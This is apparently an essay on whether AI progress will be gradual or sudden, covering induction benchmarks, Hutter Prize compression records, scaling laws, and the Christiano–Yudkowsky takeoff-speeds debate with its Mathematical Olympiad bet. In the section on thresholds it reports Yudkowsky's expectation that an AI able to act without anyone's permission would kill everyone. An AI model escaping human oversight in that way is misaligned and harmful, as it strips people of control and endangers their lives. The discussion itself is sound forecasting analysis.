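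When a model can choose its own tests, it has to choose informative ones. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a hidden rule and let them ask about other triples. Many assumed that the numbers had to go up by two and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12, which also obeyed the rule. The rule was only that the numbers increase, so 1, 2, 10 would have obeyed it too, but people who never tried a triple they expected to fail could not find that out. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) has language models play a similar game, in which they must state their current hypothesis before each test and announce a final guess once they are confident. It also cites research from the same year in which written-out reasoning sometimes made induction worse. Reasoning gives a model more opportunities to correct a bad hypothesis, but the model may use them to elaborate its first one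 instead.

### Finding a rule and applying it

A model can fail a test of induction either because it did not find the rule or because it found the rule but misapplied it. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoids this ambiguity by asking the model to write down the rule. The model sees each string before and after a hidden rule changes it, and a program compares the model's answer with the true rule.

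One possible rule is "*a* becomes *b* when it follows *b*". If this refers to letters in the input, *baab* becomes *bbab*, because the second *a* follows another *a*. If it refers to letters already written in the output, *baab* becomes *bbbb*, because the letter before the second *a* has already turned into *b*. The benchmark includes both kinds of rule, and a third kind that works backwards from the end of the string.

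These rules are among the simplest that linguists and computer scientists have classified. If a rule depends on at most two neighbouring letters of the input and the alphabet has two letters, the six examples *a*, *b*, *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* are enough to identify it. Even with five letters and a window of three, when there are around 4 × 10³⁷ candidate rules, an ordinary algorithm can find the right one quickly from a modest set of examples. Hua and colleagues always included enough examples to determine the rule, but the best models they tried still had trouble, including o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. Performance depended strongly on how many further examples the prompt contained, although the algorithm would not have needed them.

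The result matters because computational hardness can't explain it. Finding the smallest automaton that fits an arbitrary list of strings is NP-hard, but a program of modest length can do this task easily. The models had not learned a general method that their hardware could easily have run. However, o3-mini is long out of date, and a current model that can write and run code might simply implement the published algorithm.

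*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer a hidden rule from demonstrations in a text game and then act on it over many steps. Some of the eight tasks have rules about the attributes of things, and others have rules about procedures. Here too, the models' ability to infer rules was limited and varied between tasks. Changing the words that described a situation made little difference. Methods meant to steer the models towards better induction helped with attributes but not reliably with procedures.

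Zheng and colleagues found that carrying out the procedure was itself an obstacle. An agent that knows the rule and gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only 36% of the time. Someone who looked only at the final score might conclude that the agent had not understood the rule.

The review by Genewein and colleagues describes a benchmark in which language models could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly but did not play it perfectly themselves. The researchers gave them up to a million tokens (word fragments) of expert play, but more examples often failed to help or made them play worse.

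Part of the explanation may be that the models learned from records of what people did. Suppose that in every record, an expert who knows which doors are locked pushes only unlocked ones. A model trained to predict these records may push a door at random and then treat its own push as evidence that the door is unlocked. A Bayesian observer could correctly infer this from the expert's push, but an agent can't infer it from its own choice. The review mentions a proposed extension of Solomonoff induction in which an agent's own actions never count as evidence about the world, though nobody has yet tested it in practice. Training the model on the results of its own actions should also help, but that requires an environment where it can act.

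### Rare sources and new ones

A network can have a low average log loss and still make large errors on rare sources. Suppose a network predicts perfectly except after one particular opening, which begins one training sequence in a million. After that opening it guesses at random for 10,000 symbols. The random guesses add at most 10,000 bits of log loss to each of those sequences, but this raises the average over all sequences by at most 0.01 bits, so training would put almost no pressure on the network to correct the fault.

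Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that this is about as bad as things can get. If a source has a share w of the prior and the network's average log loss is η bits above the minimum, the network's total squared error on that source is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The first term is the error that even the exact Bayesian predictor might make while identifying the source. The second comes from imperfect training and can be very large for rare sources. Under Solomonoff's prior, w halves with each extra bit of complexity, so the possible error from imperfect training doubles, while the limit on his exact predictor's error grows only in proportion to complexity. But averaged over all sources, weighted by their share of the training data, the extra error is only of order η.

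This could explain why a model does well on most benchmarks but fails badly on something obscure. But the theorem shows only that a low average loss allows such failures. A network that has learned general methods from common sources may still apply them well to rare ones. Li and Teng's result also suggests making important but rare tasks more common in the training data. If a task becomes 100 times more common and η stays the same, the second term falls to a hundredth of its size.

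Even a perfect Bayesian may predict badly when a source is missing from the training data. Suppose the network trained on the two kinds of biased coin is now given a fair one. After 100 tosses, heads may well be ahead by ten, which favours the 80% coin over the 20% coin by about a million to one. The network would then predict heads with 80% probability and lose an average of 1.32 bits per toss, whereas always predicting 50% would lose only 1. More tosses would not help, because neither of the network's hypotheses is right, but including fair coins in the training data would.

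No training set can include every future problem, so a generally intelligent machine would also have to extend what it has learned. Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Model Successor Functions*, use counting as an example. Children first learn one, two, three and four as separate cases. Then they notice that adding an object always moves them to the next number, and they can count much larger groups. Chang and Bisk report that neural networks do not generalize in this way. They define a class of such problems, in which each level of difficulty follows from the one before by the same simple operation, such as adding another pair of nested brackets. A learner that finds the operation can solve harder cases than any it has seen. The definition excludes unreasonable demands, such as expecting a network trained on mazes to write poems.

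A reasoning model can attempt this by putting the operation into words and applying it repeatedly, but errors in execution accumulate. If models continue to need examples of most kinds of problem, developers will have to add training data one area at a time, and progress is likely to be gradual. A training method that reliably found the operation behind a series of cases would reduce the need for examples in many areas at once, so it is a more plausible candidate for a key insight than a faster search through programs.

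## The argument that progress slows as it does in data compression

In a 2011 LessWrong debate about whether AI progress would be gradual, well before anyone had trained a large language model, one participant predicted that machine intelligence would improve as data compression had, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The prediction was specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

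### A forecast from 2011

The participant was objecting to a "key insight" model of how AI might arrive. In this model, one researcher, who could be anyone in the field, has the crucial idea, and humanity survives only if that researcher takes safety seriously. If 5% of researchers do, humanity has a 5% chance of survival, and persuading another 5% would double it.

The objection starts from the claim that inductive inference is the core technical problem of machine intelligence. Induction is closely related to compression, because a good predictor makes a good compressor. Compression programmers found the easy gains early and have had to work harder for smaller gains since. On this view, progress in machine intelligence should slow in the same way, so it is a mistake to imagine one person having the decisive idea.

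The participant also quoted another writer, who had drawn a similar conclusion from genetic algorithms. These programs keep a population of candidate solutions, vary them at random and retain the best. In that writer's experience, improvements became smaller and rarer as the search went on, apart from an occasional discovery that opened up new possibilities. On this view, anyone who wanted to show that a hard takeoff was possible would first have to demonstrate an optimiser whose improvements did not dwindle.

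Another participant asked how anyone could be confident that only hard work on known problems remained. There might be zero, one or several key insights left to find, they said, and the next step was to estimate the probability of each. The first participant conceded that an intelligent machine also needs goals and a way to narrow its search through possible plans, but maintained that induction was the key technology.

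### Whether prediction is the core of the problem

The computer scientist Mahoney (2006) had already argued in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a typed conversation. A machine that could calculate how likely a person was to give each possible reply could pick replies with those probabilities, and nobody could tell its answers from a person's.

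Others in the 2011 debates were not convinced. A defender of the compression view compared induction to lift in an aircraft, which is the most basic thing a plane needs, though not the only one. An opponent answered that ancient China had paper planes without a theory of flight, whereas AI researchers had a theory of intelligence but no paper brain.

Language models are a good candidate for the paper brain. Developers first train them to predict text, in line with the compression view, and the resulting models can write software and prove theorems, so the claim that induction is central has held up well. But developers then train the models further by rewarding correct answers and completed tasks, which can make a model much better at mathematics without lowering its log loss on ordinary text. Ability can therefore also improve in ways that a compression score does not measure.

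### Twenty years of the Hutter Prize

The best record of progress in compression comes from a contest that Marcus Hutter set up in 2006. Contestants compress an extract from English Wikipedia so that a program can restore it exactly. The extract was 100 megabytes (a file called enwik8) until 2020, when it became one gigabyte (enwik9). A contestant who beats the record by x% wins x% of a nominal €500,000, but only if the improvement is at least 1%.

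The table below uses the sizes and dates in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, with yearly rates calculated from them.

| Date | File | Total size (MB) | Bits per byte | Reduction | Reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 (baseline) | enwik8 | 18.32 | 1.47 | | |
| September 2006 | enwik8 | 17.07 | 1.37 | 6.8% | 13% |
| May 2007 | enwik8 | 16.48 | 1.32 | 3.5% | 5.4% |
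| May 2009 | enwik8 | 15.95 | 1.28 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| November 2017 | enwik8 | 15.28 | 1.22 | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| July 2019 (baseline) | enwik9 | 116.67 | 0.93 | | |
| May 2021 | enwik9 | 115.35 | 0.92 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| July 2023 | enwik9 | 114.16 | 0.91 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| February 2024 | enwik9 | 112.58 | 0.90 | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| September 2024 | enwik9 | 110.79 | 0.89 | 1.6% | 2.7% |

Up to 2017, the yearly improvement in the record fell from 13% to 0.5%, as expected from the 2011 argument. It picked up in 2024, perhaps because contestants could by then read the source code of recent winners, which had not been available for the enwik8 winners. The September 2024 record still stood in April 2026.

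The recent gains have come from many small changes. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's *fx2-cmix*, which holds the record, is a revision of Orav's previous winner. They added processing specific to natural language, put the Wikipedia articles in a better order, and removed some of the program's predictors to make time for more useful ones. A later submission, *cmix-obias*, combines 15 optimisations that make an earlier program 76% faster, and uses the time saved to run a larger neural network.

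In *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the Hutter Prize's page of questions and answers, Hutter predicts improvements of at most 1% a year for the next 20 years or so. He also estimates, from Claude Shannon's research on how well people predict English text, that humans might be able to compress enwik9 to 75 megabytes. At 1% a year, the record would take about 39 years to reach that size. But he says somebody could make a 20% breakthrough tomorrow. That would equal about 22 years of progress at the 2019 to 2024 average of about 1% a year, and would count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure.

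Returns to computing time also diminish. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks more than 200 programs on enwik9 without the prize's limits on time and memory. The common program gzip takes 101 seconds and produces a file of 323 megabytes. Another program, lpaq9m, takes about nine times as long and produces a file 55% smaller. The prize winner takes 313 times as long as lpaq9m, just over three days, and produces a file 23% smaller than lpaq9m's. The programs ran on different computers, so the times are only roughly comparable, but hardware differences could not account for a pattern this strong.

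The contest is limited evidence for this argument. Few people enter it, and even the 2011 participant who offered compression as the model conceded that the field was unpopular. With only a handful of programmers competing for a small prize, progress may be slow even if large gains are available. In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk on the contest, Fraser (2026) also suspects that recent entries are overfitted to enwik9, and asks whether a system that compresses it better is more intelligent. About a quarter of the file consists of tables, links and formatting codes, so a program can improve its score without learning anything more about the world.

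### How the rules keep out large models

The contest's limits also exclude the methods that transformed AI. The Hutter Prize rules allow 10 gigabytes of memory, no graphics processors, and about 49 hours on a single core of the organisers' test laptop. They count the total size of the program and the compressed file, and forbid any outside data. Otherwise a contestant could store all of Wikipedia in the program and submit an empty compressed file.

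A language model's parameters count as part of the program. If a model saves 0.01 bits per byte on a one-gigabyte file, it saves 1.25 megabytes in all, so a model larger than that increases the total size. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a modern model one terabyte larger than its rival, saving 0.01 bits per byte, would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size. The paper concludes that the contest has become practically irrelevant to AI, and proposes scoring models on future edits to Wikipedia instead. Nobody could store those edits in advance, so the model's size would not need to be counted.

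A compressor can get around the size rule by starting with an untrained network and training it along the way. It predicts each piece of text, encodes it, and then trains the network on it. The decompressor repeats this training exactly, so nobody needs to store the parameters. The program at the top of Mahoney's ranking, nncp, does this with a transformer. It takes almost three days, and its total of 107.3 megabytes is only 2.8% smaller than the prize winner's on the same ranking.

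Models that have already learned from other text do much better. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) used a small language model to compress enwik8 to 0.94 bits per byte, not counting the model's parameters. This is 23% less than the 2017 prize record, a bigger reduction than contestants had made in the previous eleven years. Counting a model larger than about 3.5 megabytes would cancel the gain. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2024) used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to compress enwik9 to about 83 megabytes. At two bytes each, those parameters take up 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the original file.

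These models had probably seen much of Wikipedia in training, so the scores partly reflect memorization. Tacconelli therefore tested the system on a document published after the model's training, and the system compressed it to only 0.72 bits per byte. This shows that the model can compress text it has not seen, though this one document may have been easy to predict.

The small gain from nncp and the large gain from pretrained models suggest that contestants are limited mainly by how much text their programs can learn from. Results for phda9, another program in Mahoney's ranking, support this. It needs 1.20 bits per byte for enwik8 but only 0.93 for enwik9, which is ten times as long. The longer file gave it more to learn from, although part of the drop comes from thousands of near-identical articles about American towns. In the 2011 argument, slow progress at compressing a fixed file served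 as a guide to progress in induction, but AI developers have never had to restrict themselves to a fixed file.

### What ten times more buys

Diminishing returns reappear when developers increase the size of the model and the amount of data. Researchers have found that a language model's loss falls along a regular curve, called a scaling law. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

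L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28.

Here L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula uses natural logarithms, so we multiply by 1.44 to get bits. The constant 1.69 (2.44 bits) is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data.

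Increasing the parameters tenfold cuts the second term by 54%, and increasing the data tenfold cuts the third by 48%. The table applies the formula to models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss (bits per token) | Gain from last step | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 5.03 | | 2.59 |
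| 1 billion | 20 billion | 3.72 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 3.08 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 2.76 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 2.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Each step requires ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, so it takes about 100 times as much computation. Each step gains about half as much as the one before. The last two rows go well beyond the models used for the fit, and the constants are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, with slightly larger exponents that make the gains shrink even faster. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling laws have predicted improvements well over a limited range, but also cite cases where simple versions fail.

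The 2011 argument was right about the shape of the curve. An optimiser that gets the same resources every year will make less and less progress. But developers have kept increasing the resources. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together, these increase effective computation about 11-fold a year, which the researchers round down to 10. At that rate, each step in the table takes two years. If spending stopped growing but the other trends continued, each step would take about three years.

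Whether this counts as slowing down also depends on the units. Each step saves half as many bits as the one before, but it always removes half of the remaining loss above the floor. A plot of the total loss therefore flattens out, while a plot of the distance to the floor on a logarithmic scale is a straight line. Neither plot shows how much the remaining bits matter.

### Many small improvements or one that grows with scale

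In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues used models released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, though the data were consistent with anything from five to 14 months. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and others that algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year for more recent models.

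These gains would support the comparison with compression if they came from a long series of small discoveries, as Genewein and colleagues think they did. Gundlach and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much computation each one saved. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold improvement. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another tenfold, for a total of under 100-fold, but the improvement they were trying to explain was 22,000-fold, as estimated by Ho and colleagues.

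Most of the difference seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network, at several levels of computation and found that the transformer's advantage grows with computation. Most of the other innovations they tested saved about the same proportion of computation at every scale. When they extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold improvement, most of it from the switch to transformers.

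A new method's advantage can grow like this even if nobody changes the method. Suppose the old method's loss above the floor falls as C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation in some suitable unit, and the new method's falls as C^−0.06. To match the new method at computation C, the old one needs C^1.2. The methods are equal at C = 1, but the old one needs ten times as much computation as the new one at C = 100,000, and 100 times as much at C = 10 billion.

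A single insight can therefore produce years of smooth progress. When researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, it was a moderate improvement at the scale of the time, and its advantage grew as developers built larger models. Someone looking only at the trend in efficiency might attribute it to a steady flow of new ideas. But if nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, developers could have applied it at once to computers thousands of times more powerful, and most of the gain might have come in one step.

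The figure of 6,930 is extrapolated from small experiments to far larger models, so it could be far off. But direct measurements show that most innovations save little computation in small models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply add up to a 22,000-fold gain. The analysis stops in 2023, and up to then the evidence favours a few large contributions over many small ones.

### What the last fraction of a bit may contain

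The 2011 argument is weakest at its final step, from slow progress in compression to slow progress in intelligence. Most of the bits in a text have little to do with reasoning and depend instead on which synonym the author chose, where a comma went, or whose name came next. A difficult inference may affect only a few words, so a model that learns to make it will compress the text only slightly better.

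Hutter illustrates this on the Hutter Prize page with a passage about web formatting from which he removed 12 words. A program could fill some of the gaps by copying nearby words. But one missing word, "two", is the number of types in a list that follows, so filling that gap requires some idea of counting. Suppose a model that can't count divides its probability equally between "two", "three", "four" and "several". Learning to count then saves it 2 bits. A page of 3,000 characters takes about 2,700 bits at the prize record's rate, so the saving is less than 0.1%.

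Harder problems change the total only slightly more. Suppose a page ends with the answer to a calculation, and a model that can't do the calculation considers 1,000 answers equally likely. Learning to do it saves 10 bits, or 0.4% of the page. If only one page in 100 contains such a calculation, the average saving is 0.004%, which is too small for the prize committee to consider.

Small reductions in loss can also have large effects on long tasks. Suppose one model chooses the right next step with 95% probability and a better model with 99%. The better model's log loss on each correct step is only 0.06 bits lower, but its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 37%, compared with 0.6% for the weaker model.

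This doesn't prove that the remaining bits are mainly reasoning. A model can also lower its loss by memorising the birth years of minor politicians. If it previously gave 100 years equal probability, each birth year it learns saves 6.6 bits, more than it saved by learning to count. The last step in the scaling table saves 0.16 bits per token, or about 160 bits over 1,000 tokens. That would be enough to get 16 of the ten-bit calculations right, but it could equally come from better guesses about names and punctuation. We can't tell which from log loss alone, so forecasting ability requires measuring it directly. Measured ability sometimes rises suddenly while the loss falls smoothly.

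### The forecast against the record

From 2019 to April 2026, the compression prize record fell by 5%. In 2019, the best language models could write a few fluent paragraphs before becoming incoherent. By October 2026, a language model had produced a candidate refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Someone who forecast AI progress from compression records would have expected much less progress than this.

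The forecast was more accurate about the mechanism. Prediction turned out to be the right training task for machines, and each further reduction in loss has required far more resources than the last. Progress has also taken large teams and huge amounts of money, contrary to the key insight model. But the conclusion that a hard takeoff was very unlikely depended on two further assumptions. The first was that the resources going into induction would grow too slowly to offset the diminishing returns, but they have grown about tenfold a year. The second was that each bit of compression would yield roughly the same gain in ability at every point on the curve, and there is no good reason to believe that.

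The requirement that an optimiser never slow down was also too strong. A process with diminishing returns can still produce rapid change if its inputs grow exponentially, and it may pass through the whole range of human ability before it slows down. How long the inputs can keep growing depends partly on whether AI systems can take over the research.

The argument is weakest at ruling out the discovery of a much better method, which is what it was meant to do. Steady progress in compression shows that researchers have not yet found such a method, but it is poor evidence that none exists. Contestants who revise the previous winner's program are unlikely to find a radically different approach, just as engineers improving piston engines in the 1920s would not have learned whether a jet engine was possible. The transformer was at least a partial example of such an approach, and it came from research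 on machine translation. It did not cause a jump when it arrived, partly because developers did not yet have the computing power to exploit it fully.

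## The argument that weaker versions come first

The slow progress of compression programs does not rule out a far better way to build a reasoning machine. Paul Christiano argues that progress will be gradual even if one exists, because people will build a poor version of it first, and the poor version will already change the world.

### Christiano's premises

The argument in *Takeoff speeds* has three premises and a conclusion:

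1. For most technologies, a slightly worse version is easier to work out than the full one.
2. Many people will see general machine intelligence coming and will invest heavily in it.
3. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would be almost as valuable.
4. So somebody will build and use the worse version first, and its effects will appear before the full version exists.

Christiano supports the third premise with an economic argument. Suppose a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, someone should have found it worthwhile to raise $5 billion for an AI that would only transform the economy, because its owner would collect six months of enormous profits. An army would have a similar incentive to buy a large military advantage a little sooner for less money. On this view, annual economic growth would pass through 30%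 on its way from 3% to 3,000%, and world output would double in four years before it first doubled in one.

Christiano's shorter post of the same year, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, uses the premises to answer several arguments for a jump. One is that very capable AI will spread much faster than today's software, because it can install itself and its users don't have to change their habits. Christiano replies that a slightly worse AI will spread at an intermediate speed. Another is that developers could train a small model and then scale it up enormously in one step. He replies that somebody will have trained a worse model before that.

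AI Impacts gives the same answer to a related argument, that developers with one very capable AI could suddenly increase the world's supply of intelligence by running a huge number of copies. A new audio player can also go onto millions of machines at once, but nothing dramatic happens because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

All these replies assume that the slightly worse version exists and is useful. If it isn't useful, they fail together.

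### When a worse version is nearly useless

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay, and the two then argued about it online. The transcript, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), contains the best-known counterexamples to the third premise.

One example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split more atoms. Let k be the average number of further splittings that each one causes. If k is 0.999, a single splitting leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) = 1,000 splittings in total, and then the reaction dies out. If k is 1.001, the reaction grows, and after 10,000 rounds about 22,000 atoms are splitting for every one at the start. A difference of 0.2% in k therefore separates a pile that dies out from a working reactor. Yudkowsky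 points out that an almost critical pile did exist about an hour before the critical one.

Anyone measuring the total number of splittings would still have known that criticality was close, because the total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. A worse version may therefore give experts some warning without being useful to anyone else.

Aircraft have a threshold too, since a machine whose wings provide 95% of the lift it needs stays on the ground. Yudkowsky observes that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. But the first aeroplane that did fly was very poor, and aeroplanes needed sixteen more years of improvements to cross the Atlantic non-stop. Aviation therefore started just above its threshold, whereas nuclear weapons started far above theirs, with a first bomb that could destroy a city.

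Christiano made much the same distinction during the exchange. For him, the main question was whether people build the first version of something before or after it would be a really big deal. He thought AI programming assistants had arrived somewhat before that point. OpenAI had released one, Codex, a few weeks earlier, and he considered it an impressive demonstration that was not yet useful.

Grace lists four features of the history of nuclear weapons that may help explain why the first ones were so powerful: the physics was new, the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, a chain reaction needs a critical mass, and scientists did not realize a bomb was possible until it was already worth developing on a huge scale. AI development also involves huge spending, but it does not obviously share the fourth feature, because people have been trying to build thinking machines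 since the 1950s and have been selling the partial results for decades.

People can also make up for a weak reasoner's faults, which they cannot do for a subcritical pile. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time almost never completes a 100-step task alone. But if a person checks its work every ten steps and has it redo any block that contains a mistake, it needs about 1.7 attempts per block and finishes the task after roughly 170 steps. People cannot help an aeroplane take off in this way, so the third premise is more plausible for reasoning than for flight, at least where checking takes less work than doing the task.

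A system may still have to reach a threshold before it can be used if people cannot make up for its weaknesses. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which must be safe in every respect before anyone allows them on the road. By then they may be far better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when the cars become common.

### How often past technologies jumped

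Christiano says his basic argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts tested that kind of claim by looking for exceptions. The group reports that it gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly, many of them in reply to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). It then chose specific measures, preferring those with good historical data, and compared each new record with the earlier trend.

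By April 2020 AI Impacts had examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 contained a jump of more than a century. In 12 trends, or 32%, a jump of more than a century was "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from any reasonable continuation of the earlier trend. Ten events produced all of these large, robust jumps.

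One of the ten was the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858. Until then, messages between New York and London went by ship, which took more than a week. For a message of 140 characters, the improvement equalled 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. Half a cable would have carried nothing, so this is another case where a worse version was useless. But the cable was also slow. Grace reports that it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also stopped working after about a month.

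Another case was the intercontinental missile. In 1957 the Soviet R-7 cut the shortest time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes, equal to around 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. Any missile that could make the crossing would therefore break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace notes that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

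Some of the other jumps fit Christiano's argument quite well, because few people had been trying to improve the quantity that jumped. The Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record known to AI Impacts was about one mile. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building. It was inaccurate, its shells were small, and its purpose was to frighten Parisians. The second premise therefore gives no reason to expect smooth progress in the height of artillery shells.

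The survey also included two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and neither contained a step equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, which led many researchers to take up neural networks. AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare AlexNet with, so its finding on image recognition is weak evidence.

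### What base rate follows

The 32% figure is too high to use as a base rate. AI Impacts picked trends that people already suspected of jumping, and describes its results as a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. Sempere suggested that perhaps a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, or 4 in 50 (8%).

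These figures also give the chance of a jump at some point in a technology's recorded history, whereas AI forecasters want the chance in a particular period. The average trend in the AI Impacts survey had 0.001 large, robust steps a year, or about a 1% chance per decade. But many of those trends include centuries in which hardly anything happened. Steps of this kind made up 1.4% of the data points that set new records. At that rate, 20 new records have about a 25% chance of including at least one such step.

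The survey measures a jump in years of earlier progress, and a century of progress is a far more demanding standard in a fast-moving field. This complicates applying the second rate to AI, though that rate may seem more suitable because AI records are broken constantly. Before 1945, explosives had taken about a thousand years to double in power twice, from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, roughly 11 doublings beyond the old record. For a quantity that doubles every year, the same 11 doublings would be an 11-year step, and AI Impacts would call it moderate.

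A fair starting estimate is therefore that any one measure of AI has about a 1% chance per decade of jumping by a century's worth of progress, and a higher chance of a smaller jump. Among 50 unrelated measures, the chance that at least one makes a jump that large within a decade is about 40%, so news of a startling leap on one test is to be expected even if most progress is smooth.

The survey sets aside quantities that start from zero. A critic could object that this omits the case in dispute, since general machine intelligence would be the first of its kind. AI Impacts replies that if a new technology starts high on something important, some broader and older measure should jump as well. The first atomic bomb, for example, was a jump in the power of explosives. An AI that suddenly transformed the economy would likewise cause a jump in people's ability to turn resources into profit. The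 group concedes that it may not have looked properly at such broad measures. It also considers a jump near human-level AI an open question, though it is unconvinced by the arguments that AI is more prone to jumps than other technologies.

### Whether the smooth curve is found afterwards

Yudkowsky objected mainly to how people use such histories, because whatever happens, somebody will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the final one. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo consisted almost entirely of known techniques, so a graph of its ingredients would look smooth even though computers' performance at Go rose abruptly. A precursor with 95% of the ideas also need not achieve even 10% of the effect. He asked which cryptocurrency had used nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

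He also thought that the effects of AI would depend on thresholds outside the technology. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months. An AI that could build houses would face the same planning laws that stop people from building them. So he expected world output to stay close to its trend until an AI could act without anyone's permission, at which point he expected it to kill everyone.

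In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano replied that he did make predictions based on his view. One was that AI would make the whole field of AI research twice as productive before anything more explosive happened. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if an old-fashioned program saved researchers some time by helping to lay out a chip. Christiano said it would count only if the entire field moved twice as fast, after allowing for every human bottleneck, and that he would be wrong if this never happened. He also proposed two ways to plot progress, by the computing power needed for a fixed task and by the quality of results for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky doubted that the first had anything to do with what mattered.

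Christiano guessed that progress in Go would look regular if plotted against spending, though he admitted that he did not know in much detail what had happened. Individual programmers had done much of the earlier work, and then a large company put a big team on the problem. Progress in a neglected field can be sudden when spending rises. He argued that the industry will have spent trillions of dollars on research by the time general machine intelligence is close, and that nobody will be able to get ahead so cheaply then.

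The reply answers the charge that any history can be made to look smooth, because Christiano committed to his measures beforehand. It gives weaker support to the second premise. Heavy investment removes easy gains from the methods that investors know about. If a hundred companies all train transformers, they may leave a very different method as neglected as Go once was.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He mentioned one political route to it. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds, he thought a hard takeoff would be very likely.

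### The Mathematical Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that could be settled soon, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for secondary-school students. Christiano recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

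In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that each company's model solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold. Olympiad officials graded Google's answers, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's at the company's request. Prediction markets had put low odds on a gold that year. According to a reader's comment on Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question has since resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation. Neither model solved the sixth problem, so his forecast about the hardest problem did better.

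Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so he scores one bit better on a logarithmic scale. Had there been no gold, Christiano would have scored about an eighth of a bit better. The result is a real but small success for Yudkowsky, because neither forecast rated gold likely.

Christiano had also written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on the steady scaling of models. He would change his mind less if an AI won gold in only some of the years without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. But he added that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

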